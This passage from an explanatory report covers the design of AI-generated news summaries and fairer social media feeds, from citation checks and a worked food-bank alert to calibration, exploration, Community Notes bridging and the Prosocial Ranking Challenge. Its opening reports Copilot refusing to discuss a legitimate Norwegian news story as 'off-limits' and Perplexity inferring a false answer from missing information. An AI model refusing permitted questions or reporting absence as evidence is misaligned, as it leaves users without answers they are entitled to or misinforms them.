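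Declining to answer or summarise does little harm in notifications, because the phone can show the original text. It is a bigger problem in a chatbot, where the user may get no answer at all. The BBC/EBU toolkit counts refusing a legitimate news question as a fault. Copilot declined to discuss one of Norway's biggest news stories, the case of a doctor accused of abusing patients, and called it "off-limits".

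A partial answer is often better than a refusal. If two reliable sources give different death tolls, the system can report both with their dates. If it finds nothing, it should say so. Perplexity failed to do this when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It found no information on the website of a Georgian television channel and concluded that, according to the channel, Musk had not.

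Leaving out high-stakes topics is a blunter form of abstention because it applies however confident the system is. Apple's suspension also applied regardless of confidence, but it covered types of app rather than subjects. Users lost summaries of football results as well as murder cases, while the phone kept summarising private messages, which can be just as serious. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* describes a chat about a difficult hike that Apple's software summarised as an apparent suicide.

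A filter by subject would be more precise. One that covered deaths, violence and arrests would have withheld the summaries about Mangione and Netanyahu. It would have needed another rule, on sexuality and other personal characteristics, to catch the one about Nadal. It would probably have missed the one about darts, because hardly any list would include that subject. Such a filter also needs a classifier that can recognise the subject from a few words. Developers can set it to withhold too much, because a needless match on a phone only means that the user sees the original.

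### Where people can edit

Willison (2024) concluded from the Mangione alert that letting a language model write headline summaries without human review is irresponsible. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, told BBC News that, apart from human oversight, companies had no systematic way to guarantee that models would never invent things.

Nobody could review Apple's summaries as they work now, because each phone combines whatever alerts have piled up on it. If a publisher sends 40 alerts in a day, there are 9,880 possible groups of three. But an editor could write or approve a short version of each alert in advance, and the phone could stack these unchanged. At a minute each, that would take 40 minutes a day. This would also prevent the software from merging stories.

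Human editing works for news because one text goes to many people. It can't be used for private messages, which no company should have staff reading, or for most chatbot answers, which the software writes on demand. It also helps only if the editor compares the draft with the source.

### Links, labels and gaps

Readers need to be able to check a summary that no editor has seen. A link helps most when it is next to the claim it supports and opens at the right passage. Perplexity ended an answer about an earthquake in Myanmar with 19 links but referred to only three in the text. Gemini made the opposite mistake in an answer about bird flu, giving each of 11 symptoms its own citation when one page covered all the main ones. Before a summary is displayed, software can check that each linked page exists, is in the reader's language and contains the claim. The first check would have caught Gemini's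 links to nonexistent articles on the site of the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, which feared readers would think it had quietly deleted them.

In the audit of medical Overviews, answers without citations scored about as well as those with them, so readers can't treat citations as a sign of quality. A citation that nobody opens may make an answer look more reliable without making it better.

Labels also have a weak record. In the memory experiments described earlier, they did not protect readers from false details, whereas correcting the specific error afterwards worked better. A company could therefore do more good by sending a correction to everyone who received a false alert than by labelling all alerts. Sending corrections is hard when each phone generates its own summaries, because the company may not know which users saw the error. Apple lets users report bad summaries but, as of early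 2025, had not disclosed how many reports it had received.

Those experiments did not test whether links lead people to check claims or merely to trust them. A useful trial would show people both accurate and false summaries, with and without links, and record which sources they opened and which claims they believed. Suppose people believe 90 per cent of both the accurate and the false claims without a link or label. If adding one reduces both figures to 80 per cent, it has made people more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. A good design would reduce belief mainly in the false claims.

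Checking also uses up the time that a summary is supposed to save. If a summary takes 5 seconds to read and the original messages take 20, a user who opens the originals a fraction *q* of the time spends

5 + 20*q* seconds

on average. This is less than 20 seconds only if *q* is below 0.75. Someone who obeyed Apple's instruction to verify every summary would take 25 seconds, longer than with no summary at all. TechRadar's reviewer turned the feature off for this reason.

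Showing the original beside the summary makes checking faster. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Overwhelmed to Overview*, built an Android app that showed notifications in the top half of the screen and a GPT-3.5 summary of them below. Few people kept using it during three months on Google's app store. The researchers then interviewed 20 people who had used it for at least a week. How much detail they wanted depended on whether they could guess a notification's contents and how critical it seemed, so a single summary length is unlikely to suit anybody. The study did not measure whether seeing the originals helped people catch errors.

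A summary can also show what it left out. "3 of 7 messages summarised" takes up little space and shows that there is more. A specific note, such as "side effects not included", is more useful because it helps the reader decide whether to open the source, but it is harder to produce because the software has to recognise that the omitted material matters.

### One alert, repaired

This invented news item is short but easy to get wrong:

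> On Tuesday, police questioned the treasurer of a food bank about £40,000 missing from its accounts. They have not arrested her. "An accounting error may explain most of it," the charity's chair said. An auditor will report in March.

A bad summary might read:

> Food bank treasurer arrested over £40,000 theft; chair blames "accounting error"

| In the summary | What is wrong | What would catch it |
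|---|---|---|
| "arrested" | The source says that police have not arrested her | Checking the claim before display |
| "theft" | The source says only that money is missing | Checking the claim before display |
| "blames" | The chair said that an error "may" explain most of it | Protecting words that express uncertainty |
| No mention of the audit | The reader can't tell that the cause is still unknown | A list of what the reader needs |

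The quoted words "accounting error" do appear in the source, so a search for exact wording would pass them. Applying all the rules gives:

> Police question food bank treasurer over missing £40,000; no arrest. Chair says accounting error "may explain most of it". Audit due in March.

This summary is about twice as long as the bad one. If the phone has room for only one line, it could show just the first sentence, which is accurate and slightly shorter than the bad summary. But that sentence leaves out the chair's explanation, and the omission is unfair to the treasurer. A filter for high-stakes subjects would withhold the summary and show the publisher's headline instead, because the story concerns a possible crime by someone neighbours could identify. If that headline were "Police question food bank treasurer over missing £40,000", it would fit on the line.

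## Design practices that make ranking fairer and feeds broader

Before improving a feed, a company has to decide what it wants more of, such as variety, exposure for little-known authors or posts that people are glad to have seen, because a feed has no source to check it against, as a summary does. The company can then change its ranking model's training data or objective, the final list of posts, or the controls it gives users. Most of these changes risk reducing engagement, and some introduce new biases.

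### Slots reserved for exploration

In the two-topic example, topic B fades from the feed because the system learns only from what it already favours. Exploration means reserving some slots for items that the ranking model would not have picked, to learn how people react to them. Suppose the system splits 20 per cent of its slots evenly between the topics and fills the rest according to the last round's clicks. A's share of the next feed is then

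0.1 + 0.8 × A's share of the last clicks

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's share without exploration | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% | 98% |
| A's share with exploration | 50% | 58% | 64% | 68% | 71% | 73% | 76% |

With exploration, A's share settles near 76 per cent instead of drifting towards 100. In a feed with 76 posts about A and 24 about B, the user clicks on 45.6 and 9.6 of them on average, so A gets 83 per cent of the clicks. A's share of the next feed is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.83, which is again about 0.76.

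The system still overstates the user's preference because it fills most slots using raw clicks. If it learned only from the evenly split slots, A would get 60 per cent of those clicks in every round and 58 per cent of the feed (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6), but the sample would be much smaller. Correcting all clicks for exposure, as described earlier, would give the same result without discarding data.

Exploration also reduces clicks. The feed with 76 per cent A gets about 55 clicks per 100 posts, 8 per cent fewer than the 60 for a feed that shows only A. The user in this example never tires of A, so the real loss may be smaller.

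*PIE* (2023) reports a live test on a video service that measured the harms and benefits of exploration separately. Some users saw exploratory videos and the system learned from their reactions, while others saw them without the system learning. Another group saw no exploratory videos but got recommendations from a model that had learned from exploration. Overall, exploration made no significant difference to how much people watched or whether they came back. A measure of connections between users and creators rose by 0.55 per cent even when the system did not learn from users' reactions.

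*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) suggests that the benefits of exploration build up slowly. In one experiment, the researchers hid a random part of a platform's catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in line with the number of items people could discover, and the loss grew over time. The satisfaction figures are predictions based on surveys. Still, a company that tested exploration for only two weeks would probably see most of the drawbacks and few of the benefits.

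### Matching the mix of a person's interests

A company can also rearrange a ranking model's output without changing the model. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, imagines a Netflix customer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A list of ten recommendations should contain about seven romances and three action films, but a system that picks the films the customer is most likely to choose may list ten romances. In a public dataset of film ratings, the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth. This customer chooses romance 2.33 times as often as action (0.7 ÷ 0.3), so even the tenth romance is slightly more likely to be chosen than the top action film.

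Steck's remedy, calibration, selects the list with the highest value of

(1 − *w*) × total predicted score − *w* × divergence

The weight *w* sets how much calibration matters. The divergence measures how far the list's mix of genres is from the customer's past mix:

divergence = sum over genres of past share × log(past share ÷ share of the list)

It is zero when the two mixes match, and it rises steeply when a genre the person likes nearly disappears. To avoid dividing by zero when a genre is missing, Steck blends 1 per cent of the past mix into the list's mix. The table uses natural logarithms and invented scores of 0.5 for each romance and 0.4 for each action film.

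| Romance and action films | Total score | Divergence | Result if *w* = 0.5 | Result if *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 5.0 | 1.13 | 1.93 | −0.52 |
| 9 and 1 | 4.9 | 0.15 | 2.38 | 0.36 |
| 8 and 2 | 4.8 | 0.03 | **2.39** | 0.46 |
| 7 and 3 | 4.7 | 0 | 2.35 | **0.47** |

With equal weights, the best list has eight romances and two action films. A weight of 0.9 produces the exact 70/30 mix.

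Calibration can also make a feed fairer to other people. The hurried user in an earlier example clicked on 20 per cent of posts by friends from their own group and 15 per cent of those from another. Calibrating a feed of 20 posts to those click rates would show the user about 11 posts from their own group and 9 from the other, instead of 20 from their own. Steck points out that when people share an account, the most active person's taste can similarly crowd out everyone else's.

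The loss of accuracy may be partly an illusion. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) considers a customer who will watch only one film. Once the list contains several good romances, another adds little, but an action film helps if the customer is in the mood for action. Under the paper's assumptions, the best list for this customer has roughly the 70/30 mix that Steck recommends.

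Past averages also hide changes in taste during the day. Spotify first calibrated its home page to each user's previous 90 days of listening, then tested a system that learned what mix of music and podcasts to show from context, such as the time of day and the device. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025) report in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* that the rate at which people played the podcasts they were shown rose by 36.6 per cent, and total listening time rose by 1.28 per cent. Spotify adopted the system in March 2025. It tries an exploratory mix 1.5 per cent of the time. Mixes close to a user's habits produced more useful data than mixes chosen evenly from all possibilities. The system is optimised only to get people to play something, so its success does not show that they want variety for its own sake.

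### Adding what the person has never tried

Matching a feed to a user's past taste can keep it narrow. In the two-topic example, after ten rounds without exploration, about 99 per cent of the user's clicks are on A, so a feed calibrated to those clicks would show almost none of B. Steck acknowledges that calibration does not help people escape a filter bubble, and suggests blending some of every genre into the target. If a fifth of the target were spread evenly over ten genres, the film customer's list would aim for 58 per cent romance, 26 per cent action and 2 per cent of each of the other eight.

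Diversity re-ranking pursues variety directly. A common method is maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed both for ordering search results and for choosing passages for a summary. The software builds the list one item at a time, always adding the item with the highest value of

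(1 − *w*) × predicted score − *w* × similarity to the items already chosen

*Ranking Across Different Content Types* (2024) applies the method to music and podcasts, and measures similarity as the share of the list so far that is of the same type. With the same film scores and *w* at 0.5, the list starts with a romance. A second romance scores 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25 and an action film scores 0.5 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.2, so the action film comes second. A list of ten ends up with five of each, however many romances the customer has watched. If the catalogue included a documentary with a predicted score of 0.3, it would come third, even if the customer had never watched one.

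Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) note in *First, do no harm* that a varied list can still be harmful, because it can include self-harm in several of its topics. Their alternative, RankAid, lowers an item's score in proportion to its psychological risk and the user's vulnerability, and raises the score of comforting items in the same way. In a simulation with film data, harmful titles made up 9.2 per cent of ordinary recommendations and none of RankAid's recommendations for a user in severe crisis.

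The accuracy measure fell from 0.220 to 0.150, or by about a third, though the researchers describe the loss as slight. A language model judged which films were risky, and the simulation included no real patients. A platform would have to infer users' mental state from their behaviour, which is intrusive and prone to error. Comforting films made up 97 per cent of the safest list, so making a feed safer can also make it narrower.

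### Scoring posts by what people say they value

Rearranging a list can't fully correct a model that predicts the wrong thing. Companies can change the objective by asking some users whether a post was worth their time, training a model to predict the answer for everyone else, and adding that prediction to the engagement score. In the earlier example with invented weights, post B beat post A by 0.54 to 0.20 because it attracted replies. Suppose 60 per cent of users would say that A was worth their time, and 20 per cent would say the same of B. If the prediction had a weight of 1, A would score 0.80 and B would score 0.74. Any weight above 0.85 would put A first.

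If irritated users ignore the survey, the model will overestimate how satisfied people are. Ranking by stated preferences also doesn't guarantee a broader feed. When Milli and colleagues reordered Twitter posts by what users said they wanted, the feeds contained fewer posts from the other political side.

People may also change their minds about a post after a few days. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which the research group calls a rough note, proposes feeds that people would still endorse weeks later. The software would ask users a few days later which items were worthwhile, interview them occasionally, and accept requests such as "I'm looking to be challenged today". It could also suggest that they stop reading and take a walk.

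Forethought has not tested such a feed, and collecting the data would be hard. Someone who sees 300 posts a day and rates three a week would label only one post in 700. People may also judge their past reading poorly. The system needs many delayed ratings to work well, but few people will provide them until it does. Forethought suggests starting with enthusiasts and using occasional interviews to interpret more plentiful data, such as clicks.

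Advertising is a further obstacle, because platforms funded by it earn more when people stay longer. Forethought suggests that add-ons that filter existing feeds could get round this, though platforms might block them, as could new services that users pay for. The experiment on ideal preferences described earlier offers some support for paid services, since people were more willing to pay for recommendations that matched what they ideally wanted to read. But users would have to pay immediately for a benefit they might not recognise until later.

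### How Community Notes rewards agreement across groups

Bridging favours content approved by groups that usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections and context to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the programme's original name, describe the model behind it. It predicts each rating, where 0 means "not helpful" and 1 means "helpful", as

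overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The software estimates these numbers using only the ratings, with no information about raters' politics. Raters who judge the same notes alike get similar leanings. The last term accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint, and the note's score measures the approval that remains. X publishes a note only if this score is high enough.

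Suppose 90 raters have a leaning of +1 and 10 have a leaning of −1, none is especially lenient, and the overall average is 0.5.

| | Helpful ratings from the 90 | Helpful ratings from the 10 | Share of all ratings | Note's leaning | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bridging note | 72 | 8 | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

For the partisan note, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the large group and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the small one, so the note's leaning explains all its support. An early version of Birdwatch, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be "helpful", would have published the partisan note and rejected the bridging one. The real model also pulls its estimates towards zero when a note has few ratings.

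Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw the selected notes were less likely to reshare the posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites later research in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. Much of the damage may be done before a note appears. In the field test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), human-written notes that succeeded took a median of 5.9 hours to do so. If a post has already had 80 per cent of the reposts it would get without a note, cutting the rest by 46 per cent reduces the total by only 9 per cent (0.2 × 0.46).

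Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, but human raters still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme, report that a year later 86 per cent more notes were reaching "helpful" status each day. In June 2026, their own AI writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of helpful ones, while using 22 per cent of all ratings. The AI writer saves raters' time by choosing posts likely to get a helpful note and by deleting unpromising notes after as few as three ratings.

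Most proposed notes still never appear. Among human-written notes with enough ratings for a fair comparison, 10.4 per cent received "helpful" status and 9.0 per cent "not helpful", so about four in five received neither. The number of raters is now a major limit, because a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to succeed.

The AI writer also learns from what raters liked before, and raters on both sides can like an inaccurate note. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97 per cent of notes about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but the study predates AI writers.

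### Where bridging falls short

The published model gives each rater a single leaning. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found that a single leaning was not enough, because raters also divided along a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that caused little disagreement between left and right, X published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little disagreement along the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most.

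Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and the researchers leave open whether X should have shown them. But the pattern means a sound correction based on official statistics could stay hidden because some raters distrust officials. The single-leaning model would record such a note only as unpopular, even though one group strongly supported it.

Smaller language communities have a shortage of ratings. X published 7.76 per cent of Greek notes, compared with 10.85 per cent of notes worldwide. When Andreou and Sirivianos compared notes with equal numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 per cent. Recruiting more Greek raters would probably help more than changing the formula.

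People will try to manipulate any signal that decides what millions of people see. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) argues that bridging is harder to fake than a vote count, because manipulators have to imitate people with opposing views. It also found that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes raise its score. In the simulations of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm became useless when between 5 and 20 per cent of raters acted in bad faith, with the threshold depending on how polarised the other raters were. A coordinated group could suppress helpful notes with one political leaning and leave the rest largely unaffected. The simulations reproduced only the basic model. X and Meta add defences against coordinated raters, so the real systems are probably harder to manipulate.

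Bridging can also disadvantage people with unpopular views even if nobody cheats. Andreou and Sirivianos cite researchers who argue that moderation by consensus pressures minority raters to side with the majority. This drawback may be acceptable for Community Notes, because a correction needs broad trust. It would be a bigger problem for a whole feed, where a campaign for an unpopular minority's rights might rank below posts that offend nobody.

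### Ranking by users' values

A platform can let users state their own ideals instead of choosing one for everybody. In the system built by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, a language model rates each post from 0 to 6 on 19 basic values, and users give each value a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). The system multiplies each rating by the user's weight for that value, then adds the results to get the post's score. If a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post about a charity auction that rates 4 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 4 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

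In the first experiment, the researchers showed 141 people two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that mattered to them. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The rate was 89.7 per cent for feeds ranked by caring but only 47.1 per cent for those ranked by respect.

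In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who moved more than one. If everybody who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed, people truly recognised their feed in about 45 and 23 per cent of trials respectively. Some participants who could move all 19 sliders complained of having too many options.

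People mostly chose weights that matched their own values, and the order of the resulting feeds was almost unrelated to X's. The experiments did not test whether using such a feed made people feel better or whether they would keep using it. The feed could also become narrower, because users tended to promote values that fit together and demote those that conflict with them. The software can only reorder posts that X's algorithm has already selected, which limits how much it can broaden a feed.

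Whoever sets the weights has considerable power. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise that a platform or a government could use the same method to impose its values on everyone. Ranking by engagement also favours some values: in their data, posts expressing pleasure and novelty dominated X's feed, although no user had asked for that.

### Five rankers tested for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of alternative objectives. Researchers submitted designs to a panel of expert judges, and the team tested three of these entries and two rankers of its own on 9,386 American users. A browser extension changed what these users saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025, which included the presidential election.

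| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowers insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
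| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. Piccardi and colleagues had found a change of about 2 degrees in their ten-day experiment with hostile posts on X.

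The polarisation result is not very secure. The researchers examined ten main outcomes. If these were independent and none of the rankers had any effect, the chance of at least one result passing the usual 5 per cent threshold would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). However, the estimated effects of all five rankers were in the same direction, which would be less likely by chance. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that changed its phone app as well might see a larger effect. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

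Engagement fell only slightly. Daily use dropped by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, a net loss of 15 seconds. Companies therefore can't assume that a less divisive feed will drive people away. But participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, one of which was among the two rankers that clearly reduced polarisation. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and challenges to people's preconceptions can be unpleasant, and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued.

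Studies disagree on whether showing people more opposing views reduces polarisation. Wojcik and colleagues recount that interest in bridging grew partly because an earlier study found that breaking up echo chambers can increase polarisation. Stray and colleagues cite a later experiment in which asking people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side reduced polarisation slightly, by about 1 degree. The type of content may explain the difference, since an informative report from the other side's press gives a reader something to consider, while a stream of attacks from its politicians may only confirm why the reader dislikes them. A ranker that aims for breadth should therefore select for quality as well as political side.

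### Controls that people find and use

The simplest control is a switch to a chronological feed. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a poll in which 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44 per cent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 per cent chronological ones.

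People say they prefer one kind of feed but use another. Most participants in the 2023 experiment on X had stayed with the default ranked feed, although they could switch to the chronological one with a tap. EU law lets large platforms keep a profiled feed as the default, so most people will probably never switch.

Switching to a chronological feed also has drawbacks. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content. Such a feed does not help people discover new accounts, and someone who follows only one political side will see only that side. It is useful for keeping up with chosen accounts but does little to broaden what people see.

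Topic controls, such as blocking a hashtag or tapping "not interested", let people correct parts of the ranking without turning it off. But few of TikTok's EU users had set up a filter, and European officials doubted that "not interested" had a lasting effect. Filters also only remove content. A person who blocks a diet hashtag gets fewer diet videos, but the ranking model still selects what replaces them. A control that adds topics, such as "more local news", would broaden the feed more.

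Plain-language instructions could combine both. A user might write "less national politics, but keep anything about my town council", and a language model would turn this into filters and weights. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest this as a next step because sliders can't express conditions, such as wanting posts about caring only when the subject is politics. Bluesky already lets people subscribe to feeds that others designed, which suits those who don't want to write their own instructions.

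Neither Jahanbakhsh and colleagues nor Forethought tested plain-language control with users. A reply such as "Done, you'll see less politics" would not prove that the feed had changed. A platform could instead show users the result, for example that national politics fell from 12 to 4 per cent of their feed in the week after they asked for less. Auditors could then check the figure against donated data.
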